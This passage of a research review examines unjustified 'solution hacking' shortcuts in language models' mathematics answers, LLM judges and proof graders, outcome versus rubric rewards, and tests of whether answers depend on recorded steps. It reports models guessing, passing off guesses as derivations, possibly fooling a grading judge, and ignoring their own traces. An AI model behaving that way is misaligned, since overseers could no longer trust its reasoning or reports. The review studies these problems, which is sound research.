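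The paper also reports that the hack rate rises from 2.2 per cent on easy problems to 28.3 per cent on competition problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, which the definition of solution hacking excludes. Part of the rise probably comes from a change of models. Ren and colleagues ran the easy problems on strong models. The two higher rates fit the six models tested first, which include the three least accurate, much better than the full set of eleven that Ren and colleagues say they cover. In mathematics those two rates are 38.3 and 41.3 per cent, while the eleven models' own rates average 35.5 per cent. The rise is smaller but still large for the strongest current version in each family, with overall rates of 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 per cent.

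Factors other than difficulty also affect the hack rate. It was 42 per cent on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but 16 per cent on PHYBench, one of the hardest sets. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be because a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula. That explanation would also apply to models with an interpreter.

Newer models do not always take fewer shortcuts. On the same set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus family, it fell from 50.3 per cent for version 4.5 to 20.4 per cent for version 4.7, then rose to 35.2 per cent for version 4.8. A different judge assessed each family, so the rates are not comparable between families.

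The rise for Opus 4.8 looks less serious in the main experiment. Its rate over all solutions was 38.2 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent for Opus 4.7, but among correct answers the two models were close, at 23.7 and 21.2 per cent. Most of the increase came from solutions with wrong answers, where the table implies a rate of about 46 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 21 per cent for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 seems to have guessed more often when it was stuck, without getting many more answers right.

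### How far to trust the judge

The judge is a majority vote of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. No model votes on its own solutions, and none is given the reference answer, because having it can affect which errors a model finds. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answer and asked them to find errors in solutions. Having the answer helped the models find many more of the errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but no more of the errors in solutions with correct ones.

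Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with them on 75.4 per cent. About 65 per cent of the solutions were sound, so a judge that approved every solution would have agreed with the experts that often. The judge found 61.2 per cent of the confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions, so about a third of its flags were mistaken. It did better in mathematics, where it agreed with the experts on 79.6 per cent of solutions and found 76 per cent of the hacks.

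Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, physicists and a pair of debating models agreed in 79.3 per cent of cases on whether a solution contained an error, which suggests such judgements are difficult for anyone.

The reported rates may well be too low overall, but not necessarily for every model. Ren and colleagues call them all lower bounds because the judge missed 40 hacks and raised only 32 false alarms. A correction that allows for how often an early version of the judge flagged solutions did raise the estimates for the three strongest models at the time, in mathematics from 31 to about 37 per cent. But when a model rarely hacks, the judge has few hacks to miss and many sound solutions to flag by mistake, so the measured rate can be too high. The true rate for a model such as Kimi K3 could therefore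 be higher or lower than the reported one.

Checking each step for errors is a poor substitute for this kind of judge. Among solutions with correct answers, a step checker flagged 53.0 per cent of the honest ones for local slips and passed 14.7 per cent of the hacks.

Yeadon and colleagues did not count missing arguments as errors, and they found a false step that undermined the argument for the answer in only two of their 154 physics solutions with correct answers. In one, the model had to say which property of a violin changes when a mute is placed on the bridge, and in which direction. It correctly answered that a resonance frequency goes down, but the reason it gave was that an amplitude decreases. The false steps in 22 other solutions were side remarks, mistakes that the model later corrected, or slips that did not affect the conclusion. Ren and colleagues, who do count missing derivations,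 flagged 5.2 per cent of the correct physics answers by three strong models. Both figures are low, and the problems differ, but strong models may leave out or merely assert an argument more often than they get it wrong.

### Grade-school problems with checkable steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on iGSM, an artificial collection of grade-school word problems. The training problems need up to 15 operations, and each problem comes with a valid solution. A program generates each problem and records which quantities the answer depends on, so another program can check every step of a solution without a judge. The models write only text and run no code.

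In one problem, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has, using arithmetic modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), and each marsh has three more manatees than that, which is 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees, so it has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16. A marsh then has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which reduces to 14.

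Suppose a model adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. It still gets 16, because the numbers of manatees and glands are both 21, and it reaches the correct answer. The checker rejects the solution because this step uses the wrong quantity.

Puduppully and colleagues tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, including some longer than any in its training.

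| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6 |

At 23 operations, just over half of the 750 invalid solutions were readable, used only names they had defined and contained no arithmetic error. Almost all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, an error a reader could find only by going back to the problem. Most of the others did not follow the required format. None of the 750 failed because of its arithmetic, so a calculator would not have fixed any of them.

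Luck may explain some of these correct answers. There are only 23 possible answers, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15 per cent of the time. On problems with 23 operations, the model produced a correct answer with valid steps for 1,626. It also answered 750 of the remaining 2,470 correctly, or about 30 per cent. That is well above 15 per cent, but guessing could still account for a fair part of it.

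In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on problems paired with solutions to other problems. It learned to write irrelevant solutions but still correctly answered 82 per cent of problems within the training range, mostly because the short problems were easy. A model trained to give only the answer got 88 per cent right, so the irrelevant text did not help.

A model trained on solutions with the words and symbols shuffled in the first 30 per cent of their sentences answered 43.5 per cent of the 20-operation problems correctly, compared with 18.0 per cent for the model that wrote no steps. None of the shuffled solutions passed the checker, so written steps can help a model reach an answer without forming a valid derivation of it.

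Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a correct answer with plausible steps is not enough evidence that the steps are valid, especially on problems harder than those the model was trained on. They do not claim to have measured faithfulness, and they warn against applying their percentages to leading models. Their model had 124 million parameters, and the main results come from a single training run. But the model was trained only on valid solutions, and its training gave it no incentive to hide anything, so neither code nor bad examples can explain the invalid steps.

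### What is left for code to explain

The grade-school experiment shows that models can give correct answers without valid derivations when they use no code. Ren and colleagues' rates suggest that strong models often do so on hard problems too. But subtracting these rates from those Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured with an interpreter would not give the effect of code, because the two studies used different models and problems, and the first counted shortcuts while the second counted missing reference steps. The only direct evidence of that effect is the comparison with and without a tool, which found a fairly small average effect on the written reasoning.

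Access to code may change which shortcuts models take more than how many they take. A model that would have guessed a formula from memory can use an interpreter to test the formula on a thousand cases, or to search for the answer instead. Researchers could measure this by giving the same models the same problems with the interpreter on and off, and having experts label the strategy in each solution using Ren and colleagues' categories. They would also need to record separately whether each solution justifies its answer, since a search can do so, as in the example of the six primes.

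An interpreter could prevent one of the faults that the experts found. A model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and an early version of the judge accepted the claim. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. The solution showed no work for the check, and a single line of Python would have factored the number.

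## How training and scoring favour bare answers, and what changes them

Developers often train models on mathematics with an *outcome reward*, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Like final-answer accuracy on a test, it is objective and easy to compute, but it doesn't record a missing derivation. Unlike a test score, the reward also affects how the model writes its later solutions.

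### Four attempts at one problem

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a code interpreter, using a typical reward of +1 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise. They gave no extra credit for code that runs, partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

Training then has to turn rewards into changes in the model. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues combine ReTool's reward with a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. (Feng and colleagues themselves used a related method, PPO.) If attempt k earns the reward r_k, its *advantage* is

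A_k = (r_k − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Cheng and colleagues give the same formula, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the key step or to a side remark.

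Suppose a model makes four attempts at a 1986 AIME problem that asks for the largest n such that n + 10 divides n³ + 100.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves that n + 10 must divide 900 and checks that n = 890 works | 890 | +1 | +1 |
| Runs a loop over n from 1 to 999 | 890 | +1 | +1 |
| Runs a loop over n from 1 to 800 | 440 | −1 | −1 |
| Proves that n + 10 must divide 900, then miscalculates 900 − 10 | 880 | −1 | −1 |

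The rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages equal the rewards. Training encourages the proof and the search equally. The last attempt has the right argument with one subtraction error, but training discourages it as much as it discourages the search that stopped too early.

Proofs can do worse than this if they are less reliable than searches. Suppose the model makes 20 attempts at another problem, ten by proof and ten by search, and six of the proofs and nine of the searches end in the right number. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The average advantage is then +0.35 for a search and −0.35 for a proof, so training makes proofs rarer even though most of them reached the right number. The outcome reward favours whichever method produces the right number more often, so it favours proofs on problems where searches usually fail.

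If every attempt in a group is right, every advantage is zero. So if a model always solves a problem by search, more training on that problem will not teach it to write a proof.

The reward also discourages a model from admitting that it has no solution, since that reply scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which exceeds −1 whenever p is above zero. If the admission scored 0, guessing would have the higher expected reward only when p was above one half. Final-answer accuracy creates the same incentive, because a blank and a wrong answer both count as failures.

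After 400 training steps, ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while a version trained without code scored 40.0 per cent after 1,080 steps. By the end, the model wrote code for nearly 98 per cent of the questions, and its programs were almost five times as long as at the start of reinforcement learning. Its average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Feng and colleagues attribute an early drop in length to code replacing long calculations. Readers would not miss those calculations, but the reward would have been the same if derivations had disappeared too, and we can't tell from accuracy or length whether they did.

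### How much of the code habit is taught

Feng and colleagues' model had already learned to use code before reinforcement learning, where the outcome reward gives no specific credit for it. They had fine-tuned the model on written solutions in which they replaced hand calculations with programs and their output.

Without such preparation, a model may hardly use code. In Cheng and colleagues' test on BeyondAIME, the thinking versions of Qwen3 averaged 0.07 tool calls per attempt at 4 billion parameters and 0.00 at 30 billion. These models were already strong at mathematics in prose. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which does not reason at length first, averaged 1.38 calls.

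The researchers then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on 16,000 solutions from one of two teachers, GPT-OSS-120B or MiniMax-M2.7. The teachers were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote many short programs and MiniMax-M2.7 wrote fewer, longer ones. The student that learned from GPT-OSS-120B made 29.3 calls per attempt on BeyondAIME, and the other made 1.2. Both students started from the same model and faced the same problems, so the difference came from the examples.

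The choice of problems can strengthen the habit. Cheng and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's solutions to problems that the teacher solved much more often with code than without. This raised the student's accuracy with the tool on HMMT 2025 to 75.0 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for randomly chosen problems, but the student learned mainly from cases in which code was especially useful. For reinforcement learning, they gave no bonus for using the tool, but they chose problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), partly because problems too hard for prose alone encourage the model to use code.

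Fine-tuning only on solutions with code made the model worse at solving problems without code. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3 to 34.1 per cent. When it had no sandbox to run code in, it often generated fake program output until it ran out of tokens, and the share of attempts cut off this way rose from 0 to 44 per cent.

Those unfinished attempts may explain the whole loss. If they all counted as wrong, the model was right in about 61 per cent of the attempts it finished. That is higher than its original score, although the problems it finished were probably easier. The training seems to have left the model with a procedure it could not complete without a sandbox, rather than made it forget the mathematics.

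Adding text-only solutions to the training examples recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 49.0 per cent, and more than halved the share of unfinished attempts, to 19 per cent. When the tool was available, accuracy rose from 75.0 to 78.3 per cent on HMMT 2025 and fell only from 53.5 to 53.0 per cent on BeyondAIME. After reinforcement learning, the finished model scored 58.5 per cent on BeyondAIME without code, higher than the starting model.

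The timing of reinforcement learning also mattered. After one pass through the examples, the 30-billion-parameter model called the tool often but to little effect, repeating checks and looping. Reinforcement learning from that point collapsed, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the outcome reward amplifying unproductive patterns. It succeeded when it started after eight passes, by which time the calls were producing useful intermediate results.

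All these results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether the model's arguments became less complete. But they show that developers can change how much a model with an interpreter relies on code by choosing different examples.

### A one-sentence instruction

The easiest remedy is to ask for a derivation. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added one sentence after each problem, telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. They also tried retraining the model on preferred solutions. The table gives the results on the 1,000 PYMATH problems, in per cent. The win rate is measured against GPT-4.1 with the tool and no remedy, and the step score comes from the process reward model.

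| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| With the tool | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| With the tool and the instruction | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| With the tool, after preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The two win rates that the paper presents as the instruction's effect, 45.6 per cent before and 52.7 per cent after, come from comparisons with different opponents. The first is the ordinary tool version's win rate against GPT-4.1 without the tool, and the second, according to the table's heading, is the instructed version's win rate against the ordinary tool version. An instruction with no effect would have produced a win rate of 50 per cent in the second comparison, so the improvement is 2.7 points rather than 7.1. If the judge compared only pairs with two correct answers,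 as in the main experiment, there were at most 251 pairs, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

The instruction lowered accuracy from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent, or by 19 problems in a thousand. The interpreter had added only 2.4 points, so this loss removed most of its benefit. The miss rate hardly changed and the step score fell by 3 points. Overall, the evidence that the instruction improves the written reasoning is weak.

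### Training on pairs of solutions

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of solutions to the same problem. The trainers prefer one solution, c, and reject the other, r. Training reduces

L = −log σ(β [log(P(c)/P₀(c)) − log(P(r)/P₀(r))]).

P is the probability the model now assigns to a solution, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to its original behaviour. L falls when the preferred solution becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula has no separate term for the final answer, so DPO, unlike the outcome reward, can favour one of two solutions that end in the same number.

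Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built their pairs from about 610 PYMATH problems kept out of the evaluation. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solutions with the one-sentence instruction. It then rewrote part of each solution to rely too heavily on program output and shorten or omit the steps in between. Both versions had to keep the same intermediate and final results, so the model being trained could not learn to prefer a solution just because its answer was different.

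The retrained model did best on three of the four measures. Its miss rate was 3.3 points lower than the ordinary tool version's, and also lower than that of GPT-4.1 without the tool. Its win rate of 58.2 per cent is unlikely to be chance, even with at most 270 pairs. But accuracy rose only from 27.0 to 27.6 per cent, or six problems in a thousand, too few to show that the training made the model better at finding answers. The more notable result is that accuracy did not fall, even though the preferred solutions came from the less accurate instructed model.

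The process reward model's step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3 per cent, although the judge rated the solutions as better. Both results could be right, because a solution with more of its argument written out has fewer gaps but also more steps that can contain a mistake. The reward model may also be unreliable on long solutions, as the main experiment suggested.

The trainers made the rejected solutions artificially, so a model might learn to avoid that style of abridgement but still use its usual shortcuts. They also retrained only GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4, which used code far more often, would have been a harder test.

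### Permission to give no answer

Ren and colleagues tried to discourage shortcuts in models that probably worked without code. They wrote four instructions:

- The *ban-list* forbids each type of shortcut by name.
- The *necessity* instruction requires the model to show that its answer must hold or that no other answer does.
- The *guardrail* explains how the judge will grade the solution and allows enumeration where the problem calls for it.
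- The *pre-commit* instruction makes the model state its planned derivation first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed.

All four let the model reply that it cannot solve the problem rigorously. Ren and colleagues feared that without that option, the model might hide its shortcuts.

They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 1,008 responses for each instruction. *Derivation-adjusted accuracy* is the share of all responses that had a correct answer and that the judge did not flag as a hack. The last column, calculated from the others, gives these responses as a share of the cases the model answered. All figures are percentages.

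| Instruction | Accuracy | Hack rate | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | No answer | Adjusted accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 34.7 |
| Guardrail | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 40.4 |
| Ban-list | 38.3 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 13.2 | 40.1 |
| Necessity | 37.6 | 9.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 | 40.8 |
| Pre-commit | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 | 40.4 |

With the strictest instruction, pre-commit, the hack rate fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models declined to answer 22.5 per cent of the time. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. Ren and colleagues infer that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts. They argue that if the models had been able to derive those answers, blocking the shortcuts should have led to more derivations and raised the adjusted score.

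The ban-list supports this well, because accuracy fell by 3.2 points while the adjusted score did not fall. Pre-commit supports it less well. Correct answers by shortcut fell from 6.8 to 2.0 per cent of responses, which accounts for 4.8 of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost. The other 3.4 points came from losing solutions the judge would have accepted.

The strict instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7's adjusted score the most, from 41.2 to 33.0 per cent, although the ban-list had raised it to 44.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score hardly changed, at 43.2 and 42.6 per cent. The average therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.7 gave up on many problems it could have solved properly.

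An adjusted score can also stay flat because two opposite changes cancel out. An instruction may lead a model to replace some shortcuts with real derivations, but also to leave unanswered other problems that it used to solve with proper derivations. On the competition mathematics problems, which were easier than the rest, the necessity instruction raised the adjusted score from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, so the models had been taking shortcuts on some problems that they could solve properly.

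The instructions may also have taught the models to satisfy the judge. Ren and colleagues developed the instructions and the judge from the same expert labels, and the judge missed about 39 per cent of the hacks that experts had confirmed. A model could therefore lower its measured hack rate by describing a guess as a derivation, without changing its method. Experts could settle how much of the improvement is real by grading the solutions written under each instruction.

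The gentler instructions look better for someone who reads the answers. All four instructions raised the adjusted accuracy of the answers the models gave from about 35 per cent to between 40 and 41 per cent. Pre-commit did no better than the guardrail on this measure, but it left almost ten more problems in every hundred unanswered.

### Rewards for whole proofs

An instruction may not overcome habits from training, so another approach is to change the reward. Mang and colleagues, who catalogued the unsound steps of a small model, proposed *rubric rewards* to discourage unjustified jumps to a correct result. A rubric lists what a good solution to a particular problem must contain, and a model scores the whole solution against it.

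Suppose a rubric for the 1986 problem gives 5 marks out of 10 for proving that n + 10 must divide 900, 2 for confirming that 890 works and 3 for the right answer. The four attempts from before then look quite different:

| Attempt | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Loop to 999 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loop to 800 | 0.0 | −1.41 |
| Proof with a slip in subtraction | 0.5 | 0 |

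The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Training now reinforces only the complete proof, and it no longer penalises the proof with a slip as if it were worthless. However, someone has to write a rubric for each problem, and a model has to apply it correctly. A rubric that requires one method could also penalise a valid alternative.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues published in 2025, uses a general verifier in place of a list of steps. A generator writes proofs, the verifier scores them, and a meta-verifier checks whether the verifier's judgements are reliable. The generator also assesses its own proof. Its reward combines the two parts as

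R = α × (score for the proof) + β × (score for the self-assessment).

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adapted this reward to Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA with 550 billion parameters. They set α to 1 and β to 0, so only the quality of the proof counted. They trained the model on 9,597 problems that it had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. The advantage formula can favour one attempt over another only when attempts differ in quality, as they do on these problems.

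They also made a second specialist by fine-tuning Nemotron on 414,890 examples. More than half (236,360) were examples of checking a proof, 67,971 showed how to repair a faulty one, and 58,543 were first attempts at proofs. The rest were checks on the proof checks. In these examples, a complete and correct proof gets 1, a generally correct one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or severe omission gets 0. By that standard, a bare search that finds the right number should not get full marks.

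### What proof-writing systems achieve

Moshkov and colleagues entered the resulting system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. It had no code interpreter, internet access or formal proof checker.

For each problem, three versions of Nemotron wrote a total of 384 attempts. Two of the versions then judged every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. If none passed, the models revised the best attempts using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The system used a final set of 48 judgements to choose between the accepted proofs. The run took about 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and generated 2.3 billion tokens for six problems.

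Progress at the IMO has been quick. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied on formal methods, finished one point short of gold. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model worked in ordinary language, and each got full marks on five of the six problems. The 2026 Nemotron system did not match that result on a different set of problems, but Moshkov and colleagues have released its models, training data and code. Leading general models also do very well when asked for proofs. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 98 per cent on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad.

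So a missing derivation is no longer good evidence that a model could not have written one, at least on competition problems. The model may have left it out because neither the question nor the training reward required it. On the hardest problems, however, models can still be unable to write a full proof. After the contest, the Nemotron system ran for another 890 processor-hours on Problem 6 and found a better solution, which independent mathematicians unofficially scored at 4 points out of 7. It made no progress on Problem 3.

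### Can models grade proofs?

A reward for proofs depends on how accurately the grader scores them. At the end of the contest, the Nemotron system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated the system's score at roughly 32 points, two more than the official result. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6, where both gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each.

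The error of two points out of 42 fell entirely on the two problems that the system had failed to solve. It also shows the limits of repeated judging, since closely related models can share a misconception and all accept the same faulty proof. If a grader wrongly accepts a faulty proof one time in ten, 16 independent judgements will almost never all be wrong, but judgements from related models are not independent. Selecting the best-scoring proof from hundreds makes the problem worse, because it favours errors that the graders tend to miss.

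Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Math Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a particular number of marks, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

The measure of agreement was *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. A difference of three marks counts nine times as much as a difference of one. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. Every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution, a marking scheme and 16 gradings of each proof. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best model reached only 0.53.

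The Nemotron verifier works in that harder setting, since it has no reference solution for the proofs it checks. But it has special training and a simpler scale of three scores, so the 0.53 doesn't apply to it directly. Graders may also do better when they only have to pass or fail a solution, as the high accuracy of Petrov and colleagues' judge suggests. The errors in Ospanov and colleagues' test were deliberately subtle, and six problems are few to generalize from.

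Most of the graders examined in detail were too generous. With the marking scheme and a standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.35 marks too many out of 7, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. A grader that is equally generous to every attempt does little harm in training, because subtracting the group's mean removes a constant error. Generosity towards particular faults is more harmful. If a grader regularly overlooks an unproved lemma, training will favour solutions that assert the lemma over those that try to prove it and make a slip.

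Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade in turn, then repeatedly judge how fair the most promising grades were. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. But the method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which trainers rarely have for new problems.

Even a specially trained grader did badly without a reference. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on artificially flawed proofs raised its agreement on such proofs from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference and marking scheme. Without them, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance. Rewarding proofs therefore takes the argument into account but often with the wrong grade, whereas an outcome reward ignores the argument and checks the final number almost perfectly.

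## Does the answer depend on the recorded steps?

A grader can tell from a proof whether it justifies the answer, but not whether the model used it to reach the answer. To test this, researchers change a recorded step and check whether the answer changes. Code has an advantage over prose because an interpreter always follows the program it runs. But this advantage covers only what the program computes, and a model can get its answer without relying on the program.

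### Editing one step

In an *intervention test*, a researcher changes one step in a model's solution without changing the problem, then has the model continue from the altered solution. If the answer depends on that step, the answer should change in the way the edit implies.

One 1986 AIME problem is to find the largest n such that n + 10 divides n³ + 100. A model writes that n + 10 must divide 900, so n is at most 890. A researcher changes 900 to 800, which implies an answer of 790, and deletes everything after it. If the model now answers 790, its answer depended on that step. If it still answers 890, it got the number some other way, perhaps by redoing the algebra or by reproducing a memorized answer to a well-known problem.

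The same step in code could be two lines, since the largest divisor of m is m itself:

```
m = 900
print(m - 10)
```

If the researcher changes 900 to 800, the program prints 790 every time, because the interpreter has no access to the problem or any memory of the exam. But the model writes the final answer, and it could still write 890 after reading 790. So the output depends on the program, but the researcher needs a separate test to find out whether the answer depends on the output.

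An unchanged answer is not always a bad sign, because the model may have detected that 800 was wrong. The test measures whether the answer depends on the written steps, and a good solver should not depend on a step that is wrong.

Chance can also change an answer, because models usually pick each word partly at random. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a version of the test that avoids this by always taking the most probable word. The test removes one step and has the model rewrite a later one, so any difference in the rewritten step must come from the removal.

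Calling a tool can also affect the answer, separately from what the tool returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studies models that zoom in on parts of an image, and separates three routes to an answer. The model can answer directly, use what the tool returns, or become more confident in its first guess just because it has called a tool. To tell these apart, the study replaces the tool's results with corrupted ones. A researcher could do the same with code by replacing a printed 890 with 640. If the model still answers 890, the program's output did not determine the answer, even if the model would have answered differently without a tool.

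### When the solver has the last word

One way to guarantee that the answer depends on the program is to stop the model from writing the answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) proposed a two-stage method for this in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the first stage, *translation*, a language model turns the question into a program or another set of formal statements. In the second, a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter or a planning program, computes the final answer from that translation.

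The best argument for treating code as a more faithful record than prose is that a solver computes the answer from the program alone, whereas a model can write out its reasoning and then ignore it. But in tool-integrated reasoning, the answer may not depend on the program, because the model writes the final answer itself and can disregard what the program returned.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only what happens after the program is written. The program may not show why the model set up the problem as it did. Suppose a model has memorized that the answer to the 1986 problem is 890 and writes a loop that tries only the values from 880 to 900. The loop prints 890, and any change to its condition or range that alters the output will also alter the answer. But the model chose that range based on the memorized answer, and nothing in the program shows this. The University of Pennsylvania's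 project page, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists making the translation stage easier to interpret as an open challenge.

Translation can also lose part of the question. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A human concludes that Harry gained knowledge, but if the translation leaves out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, the solver returns "uncertain".

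*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition combines whether the recorded steps produced the answer with whether they are correct, and the two are better kept separate. In the Harry example, the formal statements were wrong for the question, but they are a faithful record of how the solver reached the answer "uncertain". Qwen's necklace program likewise produced the answer 75, although the arithmetic it copied from the prose was wrong.

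### Twelve models and their edited working

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of whether models follow their own recorded steps. It tested twelve open models, with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. In each task, the model first writes a structured intermediate record, such as a completed checklist, and then a decision. The researchers chose tasks where a fixed rule C computes the correct decision from the record, so every edit to the record implies exactly one new decision.

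One of their examples uses this function, with the call f(3):

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The model traces the program without running it, writes that y is 4, and correctly answers 8. The researchers then change the recorded value of y to 7 and ask for the return value again, with the function still visible. A model that relies on its trace should now answer 14.

They measured consistency twice. If the model's original record is m and its decision is y, the first measure is the share of cases in which C(m) = y. The second also requires the model to follow the edited record m\*, so that

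C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*,

where y\* is its decision after the edit. If a model's decisions match its records in 70 of 100 cases, but only 46 still match after the edits, the gap is 24 percentage points. The averages below, in per cent, cover all twelve models.

| Task | Recorded steps | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | True or false for each item in a rubric | 63 | 46 | 18 |
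| Checking factual claims (AVeriTeC) | Answers to supporting questions | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| Checking claims against a table (TabFact) | A formal query | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| Predicting a program's result (CRUXEval) | The value of each variable, line by line | 46 | 23 | 24 |

(The gaps come from unrounded averages. The paper gives those for the three tasks other than TabFact as about 18 to 23 points, slightly less than its own rows imply.)

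The small gap on TabFact isn't very reassuring, because most models' decisions didn't match their queries even before the edit. On the other three tasks, a fair share of the models' apparent consistency disappeared after the record was edited. Somov and colleagues conclude that models treat such records as context that influences a decision but doesn't determine it.

Qwen3-235B, the most capable of the twelve models, depended least on its traces. It predicted the results of 71 per cent of the programs correctly, the best score. Its answers matched its own traces 74 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent of its answers also passed the test after the edit, probably because it could work out the result directly from the function. In the example above, a model that ignores the false value of y gets 8, which is the right answer. A model may therefore fail the test because it is good at the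 task, as well as because its trace is misleading.

The models may have taken the edit for a mistake, so the researchers tried telling them that the record might have been altered and should take priority over the original context. A stronger version of the instruction called the record "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". On the program traces, Qwen3-8B's result stayed at 30 per cent with either version. On the fact-checking task, the stronger version raised Qwen3-32B's result from 50 to 76 per cent but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 10 to 1 per cent. Preference training worked better for Qwen3-8B in grading, where consistency before and after the edit rose from 52 to 73 per cent. In fact-checking, the same kind of training raised its accuracy from 63 to 92 per cent but did not make it follow the edits more often.

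Models generally followed an edit more often when it broke a correct record than when it repaired an incorrect one. This difference may not be due to the kind of edit, because the repair tests used only cases where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder.

A model also seems to rely more on its text when it needs the text. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted flawed steps into a small Qwen model's reasoning about whether music-playlist requests were harmful. In "easy" cases the flawed steps affected the model's internal activity only slightly and briefly, while in "hard" cases the effect lasted for several steps. But they defined a case as hard if the flawed steps damaged the model's decisions, which built in some link between difficulty and reliance. The new evidence is that the internal activity changed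 as well.

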